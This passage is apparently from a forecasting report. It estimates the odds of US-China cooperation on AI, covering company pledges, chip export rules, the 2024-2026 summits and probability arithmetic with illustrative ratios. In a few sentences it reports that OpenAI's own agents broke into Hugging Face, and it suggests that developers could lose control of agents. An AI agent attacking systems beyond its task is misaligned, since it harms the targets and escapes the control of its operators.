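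Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to government-led work. Neither the letter nor the statement committed any company to stopping anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that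 Meta had independently delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It doesn't count on the five-level scale, because only one of the two governments took part. Its auditors could still be useful later, because companies used to outside examiners have less to fear from a treaty's inspectors, and the government would learn what those inspectors need to see.

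### Revenue, competitors and chips

The companies calling for a slower pace are also growing fast. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion at the end of July. In September Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. DuPont could give up CFCs and keep about 98 per cent of its sales, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

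Competition also limits what one company will do alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Like DuPont, it seems willing to accept limits if its rivals, which include Chinese companies, accept them too. According to Willison, Amodei warned again in July that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. That risk is a reason to want China in an agreement, but also to keep racing if it doesn't join.

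Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier systems, gains by contrast from better relations between the American and Chinese governments, as long as they do not agree to use fewer chips. Its revenue in the quarter to 26 July was $96.2 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centres. It forecast $108 billion for the following quarter on the assumption that it would sell no data-centre chips to China, so any relaxation of the export rules would add revenue.

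Nvidia might even profit from verification. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million chips with ones that keep signed records at $120 billion, which AI companies would pay to whoever sold the new chips. This is the closest parallel in AI to DuPont's substitutes. So far Nvidia has not treated verification as a business opportunity. In August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator questioned it about possible back doors in its chips, the company publicly opposed building in remote controls. Its customers would have to want verifiable chips, or governments would have to require them.

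### Chinese developers and open models

Most leading Chinese developers are private companies too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Alibaba and ByteDance are large internet businesses. The Chinese government has much more power over them than Washington has over American companies. Since August 2023, many public AI services in China have needed a security assessment and registration with the authorities. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin.

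Beijing could therefore impose a limit on its companies faster than Washington could, and with less open resistance, but it would have more trouble convincing outsiders that the companies were complying. An American company that broke an agreement might face lawsuits, reporters and former employees willing to talk, and these checks are weaker in China. Beijing's power over its companies also doesn't guarantee that it knows what they are doing. A Chinese developer could lose control of an agent as easily as OpenAI did.

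Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In September, the three highest-scoring open-weight models in a comparison published by the Chinese company Xiaomi were all Chinese. The best scored about 46 on an index of general ability, against 58 for the leading closed model, made by Anthropic. No government or company can recall a model once others have copied it, so a limit would have to apply before release. Under such a limit, Chinese companies would give up one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

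Open release makes one part of verification easier because an inspector can't steal weights that are already public, although a developer's data, methods and unreleased models remain secret. Chinese companies that publish their best models may therefore have less to lose from inspections than American companies that keep theirs closed. That partly offsets the Chinese state's preference for secrecy.

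### Veto or channel

Private firms can act as an extra veto on an agreement. If the leading American companies opposed a verified limit, they could lobby the Senate, fight the necessary laws and argue that China would cheat. Suppose the limit would have a 9 per cent chance if the government owned the developers, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose also that the companies have a 60 per cent chance of opposing it, and that their opposition would halve its chances. The probability is then 0.09 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and a forecaster who has already allowed for the danger that verification poses to trade secrets would need a smaller reduction.

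The opposite view is that restraint can spread through companies without a treaty. DuPont helped persuade customers and other producers to accept international limits, although European companies suspected that it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. AI developers could adopt the same tests, auditors and rules for pausing, and governments could later write those practices into an agreement. American companies have begun to do this. Extending the practices to China would be harder, because calls from the leading companies for everyone to slow down can look there like an attempt to protect their lead. Common practices might still reduce the danger, but under the test set out earlier, an agreement between companies would not count as cooperation between the governments.

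The veto matters more for a verified limit on frontier training. Private firms lower the estimate for such a limit somewhat, though by less than the problems of verification and mistrust do. The reduction should shrink if the companies begin to support a specific limit that would cost them money, or if Washington makes access to chips depend on inspections. The estimate for a pledge against a narrow harmful use rises slightly, because companies have little reason to oppose it and several have already called for international cooperation.

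The role of private firms strengthens the case for a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have spent those days deciding whether the US government had ordered the attack, and Washington would have needed a quick way to tell them it had not.

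## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

By the end of November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had made one joint pledge about AI and agreed to set up one emergency channel. They had not begun to negotiate a verified limit. The table places their main meetings on the five-level scale.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Do the two governments' accounts match? | Level |
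|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks | Mostly, though each also complained about the other | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes | 3 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Some discussion | Unclear | 1 |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, except for the name of the technology | 2 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI | Only in part | 1 on the Chinese account, 3 on the American |

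### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised China's misuse of AI. China's Foreign Ministry also called the talks constructive, but said its officials had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

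In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither offered a way to check it, so it counts as a pledge without verification (level 3). It also required little of either government, because the United States had made the same promise on its own in 2022 and China had shown no wish to let a machine make that decision.

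The United States and China have not moved steadily towards agreement at international meetings on AI. In February 2023 both endorsed a call in The Hague for responsible military use of AI, and that November both endorsed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. In September 2024 the United States endorsed a more detailed text on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. In February 2025 China signed a general declaration on AI in Paris, but the United States refused. Neither signed the next text on military AI, in Spain in February 2026.

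### Beijing and Washington

China's published account of the May 2026 summit does not mention AI. On 24 July, however, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two presidents' "important consensus" on AI. The presidents had therefore reached some understanding by then, most likely in Beijing, but neither side has published it, so it can't count as a pledge.

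The September summit produced more. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads American relations with China, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then met Trump in Washington. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that it had produced no formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House released a list of outcomes, two of them on AI.

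ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Both include a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials kept using their own. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that Beijing was ready for the intergovernmental dialogue and again called for a central UN role, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

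The channel is at level 2, but the two countries have only agreed to set it up. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. In November The Straits Times still described the channel's scope and operation as unclear. That pace was not unusually slow, since the 1963 hotline opened ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it, and ten weeks from the Washington summit would be early December.

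A crisis line also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries have talked more recently. Officers from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A level 2 forecast should therefore state whether an agreement is enough or whether the two governments must show that the channel works.

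### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military AI, or the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

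Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). He announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without giving details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Bessent made the stronger claim in an interview with CNBC that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

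A promise that humans will take part in every military decision would stop a drone from choosing its own target, but a promise that covers only the start of a major operation would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation. The looser promise would require almost no change from either military. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy can. He warns that without clear limits, commanders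 under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's wording. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Xi's phrase about human control does not show whether he accepted a new military commitment in Shenzhen, because he had already used it at the White House in September, as the Indian news site Moneycontrol reported at the time. Some coverage nonetheless put the phrase beside Bessent's remarks, as if the two supported each other. Bessent may still have given a fair account of what Xi said in private. The two governments could also have understood the same conversation differently.

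A pledge counts as level 3 only if both governments publish it, because a forecaster who accepted one government's account would have to count many pledges that the other might never have made. The Lima statement meets that test, but the Shenzhen one does not.

### Chips, rented computing and copied models

The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It has since both tightened and loosened its policy. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have extended chip controls to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect. That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip.

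By contrast, the rule of 16 November 2026 increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted remote access to chips. Chinese companies get remote access by renting computing power in foreign data centres. Because the chips never enter China, a rule that covers only shipments to China does not prevent this access. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

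According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Treasury, which runs the AI talks with China, therefore helped write the latest restriction on China's AI industry, three days before the presidents met. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but the meeting went ahead despite the threat and a spying scandal at Nvidia that China's Foreign Ministry had called a smear.

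The talks and the export restrictions can seemingly both continue, at least while the talks require little of either government. A verified limit would be harder to keep separate from the restrictions. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips. As Chinese developers switch to Chinese chips, security features built into American chips would cover less of China's computing power, and inspectors would also need the cooperation of Chinese chip makers. China might also demand looser export rules in return for accepting inspections. On 20 November Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling it none.

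American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models, but they give no source, and they disclose that an AI model wrote most of that section of their paper. Anthropic's claim is more specific, but it competes with the companies it accuses. An American company that believes its rivals are copying its products will be reluctant to show inspectors how it makes them.

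Neither government has offered to slow development. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the CNBC interview, adding that Chinese models were dangerous and that AI-based attacks came from them. His claim about attacks is too broad, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The main evidence that China has refused to slow down is David Sacks's statement in September that Beijing had rejected the idea. Chinese officials have called for AI to stay under control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

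### How analysts read the record

Optimists think the new arrangements matter more than their modest wording suggests. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites analysts who thought the AI channel might be the most important result of the September summit, ahead of the extended tariff truce. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough, but thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help the two governments communicate after incidents like the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

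Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. If he is right, a narrower lead could make talks less likely, even though it would bring the two countries closer to the parity that earlier arms control often required.

Chan is also sceptical of anything larger, and considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two views are compatible, because a leader who feels safe enough to talk may see no need to accept limits.

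Dodge and Hochberg oppose negotiating with China at all. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, as the country behind, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents for cheating. They recommend that the United States and its allies use their control of chips and chip-making tools to restrict China without its cooperation.

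Since 2023, China has looked more like a government that avoids specific commitments than one trying to draw Washington into promises it plans to break. An unverifiable pledge on military AI would suit a plan to cheat, yet China did not publicly endorse one after Bessent announced it. China also declined the more detailed military text in Seoul. Cheating is still a real danger, as the Soviet germ programme showed, but avoiding specific commitments is equally discouraging for anyone hoping for a verified limit.

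Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests it is more useful to measure success by whether the presidents' agreements become working arrangements that no longer need a president to settle every dispute. The Geneva talks failed by this measure because they stopped after one round. It is too early to judge the dialogue agreed in September.

### What the record should do to an estimate

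By November 2024 the two governments had reached "level 3 or higher" on an AI subject, as someone could have correctly predicted in 2023. Because this has already happened, it would be a mistake to give it the historical rate of 76 per cent today. A forecast made now has to be about something new, such as a second published pledge or a channel that both sides have used.

For these new outcomes, the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the record would be if the outcome were coming than if it were not. Multiplying the prior odds of an outcome by this ratio gives the updated odds. The figures below are invented to show the difference between the levels.

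| Outcome | Chance before | Chance of this record if the outcome is coming | Chance of this record if it is not | Ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new published pledge | 40% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 67% |
| A verified limit | 5% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |

Three summits in seven months that dealt with AI in some form should raise the estimated probability of another pledge by a lot, but that of a verified limit by only a little. The summits would be surprising if the two governments had no interest in another pledge, but much less surprising if they never meant to accept inspections. Talks commit neither government to much, and both can use them to calm markets and avoid accidents while they compete.

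The earlier table of seventeen attempts supports this. Nine ended in an unverified pledge, and none of the nine led to a verified limit on the same technology within ten years (95 per cent Wilson interval, 0 to 30 per cent). The 1963 test ban came closest. Eleven years later the superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions, but they did not agree on inspections for it until 1990. None of the three verified limits grew out of an earlier pledge on the same weapon. The best historical counterargument is that the hotline and the test ban improved relations enough to make the missile talks possible, though those talks did not produce an agreement until 1972.

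A practical step towards verification would justify a larger change at level 4. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to try out their methods, and the inspection rules for the 1974 treaty followed two years later. A comparable step for AI would be a joint trial of devices that monitor a data centre, or an exchange of lists of large chip collections. Washington and Beijing have announced no such step. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models is useful, but it only covers how each country checks its own systems and would not help either check the other's.

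The next scheduled opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, which Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). If both governments published the promise that Bessent described, Shenzhen's disputed pledge would clearly count as level 3. The estimate for a verified limit should barely change unless the text also gave each side a way to check the other.

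## Working out an estimate, and checking it

Suppose the question is whether the American and Chinese governments will sign and publish a verified limit on frontier AI by 31 December 2030. At the end of November 2026, just over four years remain.

Three of the seventeen past attempts, or 18 per cent, reached a verified limit, and a more generous coding gives 29 per cent. A starting rate of 20 per cent lies within that range and keeps the arithmetic simple.

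The next step is to turn the probability p into odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 20 per cent chance is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 0.25, meaning one success for every four failures. Each important difference between AI and the past cases then gets a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability. The method uses odds because multiplying a probability can give a result above 100 per cent. Doubling a 60 per cent chance gives 120 per cent, whereas doubling the equivalent odds of 1.5 gives odds of 3, which is 75 per cent.

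For a feature such as being hard to verify, the ratio is the share of successful attempts that had the feature divided by the share of other attempts that had it. Six of the fourteen attempts that did not reach a verified limit concerned technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart: gas (twice), atomic energy, biological weapons, anti-satellite weapons and hacking. None of the three successful attempts did. The ratio is therefore zero, which would mean a verified limit on AI could never happen, but three successes are too few to support that conclusion. A common correction adds half a case with the feature and half a case without it to each group, which makes the ratio (0.5/4) / (6.5/15), or 0.29. A higher ratio of 0.5 is reasonable for AI, because a limit on large training runs would apply to chips and buildings that inspectors can count.

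The table of attempts has no similar figure for private firms, because governments owned or commissioned most of the technologies in it. A ratio of 0.7 allows for lobbying, court challenges and the need for new laws. It excludes trade secrets, which are already counted under verification. The odds are now 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0875, a probability of about 8 per cent.

The stakes could raise or lower the estimate. If both governments came to fear a disaster that would harm them both, a ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.175, a probability of about 15 per cent. At present neither seems to fear it enough, and both hope to win. A ratio of 0.7 for those beliefs lowers the odds to 0.061, a probability of about 6 per cent.

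All these ratios are judgements rather than measurements, and a careful person could defend 0.3 or 0.7 for verification instead of 0.5. Stating them as numbers still lets other people see which one they reject, and numbers seem to carry information in this field. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing the numbers with verbal categories made them less accurate.

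### Allowing for the deadline

The 6 and 15 per cent chances of success apply only if the two governments seriously negotiate a limit, which they have not begun to do. The SALT I talks opened in November 1969 and took two and a half years, and the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles took almost three. Negotiations on AI would therefore probably have to open by the middle of 2028 to finish by the end of 2030.

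| | Present beliefs continue | Both governments come to fear a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this by mid-2028 | 85% | 15% |
| Chance that serious negotiations open by then | 25% | 60% |
| Chance that they produce a verified limit | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| All three multiplied together | 1.23% | 1.34% |

The two products add up to 2.6 per cent, or about 3 per cent. The chances in the first two rows are also judgements, but a survey gives a rough check on the 15 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives 16 per cent. The check is rough because governments might ignore such an accident,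 or become frightened without one.

More than half of the final figure comes from the less likely column. The estimate would be 9 per cent if both governments already feared a shared disaster, and 1.4 per cent if they were certain not to fear one by 2028. Evidence about what leaders believe should therefore move the forecast more than another summit would. The three summits of 2026 have no separate ratio because they already affect the chance that negotiations will open.

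### The same steps for a pledge

For a new published pledge on any AI subject, the starting rate is 13 in 17, or odds of 3.25 to 1. The ratio for verification is about 1, since its difficulty makes some pledges more likely and others less. Private firms have little reason to oppose a pledge against a narrow harmful use, so the ratio for them might be 1.1. This raises the odds to about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78 per cent. The two governments already discuss AI, and they agreed on the 2015 hacking pledge within months, so this estimate uses an 80 per cent chance that they seriously negotiate another pledge in time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a final estimate of about 62 per cent.

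A pledge to limit frontier training is much less likely, because hostile rivals have rarely made unverified promises about something both urgently wanted. A ratio of 0.2 reduces the odds to 0.65, a probability of 39 per cent. Multiplying this by the 30 per cent chance that negotiations on a limit open in time (the average of the two columns above) gives an estimate of about 12 per cent. A forecast needs to specify which pledge it means, because the probabilities differ fivefold.

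### Two analysts

Two invented analysts, Ana and Ben, both use this method to estimate the chance of a verified limit by 2030. Ana thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons in its danger and importance to governments, so she starts from the six nuclear attempts, half of which succeeded. She then lowers that rate a lot because missiles were easy to see and AI would be harder to verify. Ben thinks AI resembles the other technologies, where none of eleven attempts produced a verified limit. He adds half a success and half a failure to avoid a rate of zero, and gets 4 per cent. He lowers his rate less than Ana does because his cases already include gas, germs and hacking, which are also hard to verify.

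| Choice | Ana | Ben | Ana's result if she makes only this choice as Ben does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 50% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Ratio for verification | 0.4 | 0.8 | 23% |
| Ratio for private firms | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Ratio for the stakes | 1.5 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Chance that negotiations open in time | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| **Result** | **15%** | **0.4%** | |

Ana's estimate is about 35 times Ben's, mostly because she starts from a higher rate. If she used his starting rate, her estimate would fall from 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent, whereas adopting either his view of the stakes or his view of the chance of negotiations would reduce it by about half.

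Neither starting rate is obviously wrong. If the three verified limits had fallen at random among the seventeen attempts, all three would have been nuclear only about 3 per cent of the time. Nuclear and non-nuclear attempts therefore probably do differ, although people noticed the difference only after seeing the results. The 20 per cent figure pools all seventeen attempts, as a compromise between Ana and Ben. More precise ratios would not bring the two much closer, but a working device that could check a rival's training run without exposing its secrets might, because AI would then share the feature that made missiles easier to limit.

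### Errors that change the answer

Ana and Ben disagree although both have followed the method. Other gaps between forecasts come from mistakes.

| Error | How it shows | Effect on the forecast of a verified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a difference twice | Two ratios rest on the same reason | If half of the reduction for firms reflected trade secrets, already counted under verification, the double counting would cut the estimate after these two ratios from 10 to 8 per cent |
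| Mixing outcomes | The starting rate counts one outcome and the forecast names another | Starting from the rate for pledges instead of verified limits gives 76 per cent instead of 18 |
| Choosing the reference class after seeing the answer | The rule for including cases changes once the forecaster knows the rate | Switching from all attempts to nuclear ones raises the starting rate from 18 to 50 per cent |
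| Leaving out the time limit | The same figure would do for 2030 and 2040 | Ignoring whether negotiations open in time raises the result from about 3 to 7 per cent |

The usual error with the sixteen-case count is to treat the chance of peace as the chance of cooperation. War followed in 75 per cent of the cases, so the remaining 25 per cent is a forecast of peace, which can come without any agreement.

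Choosing the class afterwards is harder to notice, because people rarely do it on purpose. The best protection is to write down the rule for including cases, and the reason for it, before working out any rate. The table of seventeen attempts does not fully meet that standard, because anyone who codes well-known treaties already knows how they turned out.

Without a date, it is also impossible to tell whether the forecast was good. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists imprecise wording among the problems that made old long-range forecasts hard or impossible to score.

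### Testing the war count on later cases

A backtest applies a forecasting method to an earlier date, using only the cases known by then, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. By 1945, 12 of the 14 rivalries on the list, or 86 per cent, had led to war. The list has two later cases, the United States against the Soviet Union and Germany's rise since 1990, and neither led to war.

The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0. The 1945 count scores (12/14 − 0)², or about 0.73, on each of the two later cases. Tossing a coin, which means always forecasting 50 per cent, scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles all these figures.)

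The count did badly, but two cases are weak evidence. If the true rate had been 86 per cent, the chance of two peaceful rivalries in a row would have been 2 per cent, so 86 per cent was probably too high for the period after 1945. If the true rate had been 60 per cent, the chance would have been 16 per cent, and the result would not be very surprising. The score also depends on luck. Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war over Cuba at one in three or more, and if that war had happened, the average score would have been 0.38 instead of 0.73. If Chan is right that Germany's recent rise doesn't belong on the list, the backtest has only one case.

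Business forecasters have far more data. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) draws candidate companies from a 30-year window and uses a backtest to choose which ones to compare with a given firm. Two rivalries are too few for a backtest to show which definition of "similar" predicts best.

Current forecasts of war are much closer to the record since 1945 than to the whole list. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, where volunteers forecast public questions, gave a 15 per cent chance of a war between the United States and China before 2050. That is about 0.7 per cent a year if spread evenly, compared with 0.6 per cent from the two rivalries after 1945 and 4.7 per cent from the full list. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 2.5 per cent chance of active warfare before 2027, which is over 2 per cent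 a year. Different people may have answered the two questions, and "active warfare" could include smaller clashes.

### Testing the count of agreements

The table of attempts allows a longer backtest. Suppose someone had gone through the table in order and forecast the chance that each attempt would produce at least a pledge, using the results of the earlier attempts plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that the first forecast was 50 per cent. Their average Brier score would have been 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 50 per cent.

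The same method scores 0.17 for verified limits, only slightly better than the 0.18 from always forecasting zero. The running rate was usually a little too high, but it was much too low when limits were agreed. Just before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements of May 1972, ten attempts had produced no verified limit, and the method gave the next one an 8 per cent chance. The agreements produced two verified limits on the same day. An estimate of 3 per cent for AI could also be much too low, particularly if a new means of checking appears, as satellites did in the 1960s.

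### What research finds about reference classes

Forecasters who look at past cases tend to be more accurate about politics. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run for American intelligence agencies. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One person based their answer on a guess about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is a starting point for working out a base rate.

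Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a computer model to recognise the use of reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, in forecasters' written explanations. Among 485 people in the 2019 tournament, use of reference classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an earlier set of tournaments the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature they tested. People who wrote longer explanations were also more accurate, but length predicted accuracy less well than use of reference classes did.

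These relationships are modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Good forecasters may also use reference classes because they are careful people. Some evidence of cause comes from an experiment in the earlier tournaments, in which the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training that covered reference classes and common biases. Training improved scores by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and working in a team improved them by 0.18. The experiment can't separate the effect of reference classes from that of the rest of the training.

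*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) notes that simple statistical models also often beat intuitive predictions in other fields, for example in graduate admissions and in predicting parole violations. But those models are fitted to many similar cases, whereas a forecaster of AI agreements has seventeen rather different ones. Karvetski and colleagues themselves warn that the outside view, their name for reasoning from past cases, will not always be more accurate, since a crude class may include cases that do not belong together.

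The time spans also differ. Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. AI changes much faster than either subject, so expert knowledge may be less useful for a four-year forecast of an AI agreement than it was for a 25-year forecast of nuclear proliferation.

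This research supports starting an estimate from past cases. It gives little evidence of how accurate the 3 per cent is, because nobody has scored many forecasts of rare agreements made several years ahead.

### Published forecasts of an agreement

The closest public forecast concerns whether the United States and China will be party to any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16 per cent for 2030 and 25 per cent for 2035, with 22 forecasters. The 2030 figure had fallen from 20 per cent in October 2024, according to Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, and Metaculus showed 19 per cent in July 2025. All these figures predate the summits of 2026.

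In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be* gave a 35 per cent chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty before 2030, and 70 per cent before 2040. Signing should be somewhat more likely than becoming a party, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. It is doubtful that this explains a gap of about 15 points for 2030, and some of the gap may come from who answered each question.

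Even 16 per cent is far above the 3 per cent estimated earlier. The site's question is broader, because a treaty with many members that only required governments to report on AI development might count. Its deadline seems to be earlier, though, since the site settled the 2025 part of the question on 1 January 2025. Even if two frightened governments were certain to negotiate, the ratios used here would imply only a 15 per cent chance of a verified limit. Anyone who gives that narrower outcome 16 per cent must therefore reject at least one of the ratios or the starting rate, as Ana does.

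Expert surveys give less direct evidence. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected the world's AI rules to be fragmented in 2035. The largest group named a US-Chinese agreement as the most likely source of a binding multilateral framework. This doesn't show that they expected such a framework, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked who would probably have driven one if it emerged. Someone who thinks a framework has a 1 per cent chance could give the same answer. Brandt and Segal's separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls a US-Chinese agreement "a dim prospect". Most respondents lived in North America, so the survey shows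 little about opinion in China.

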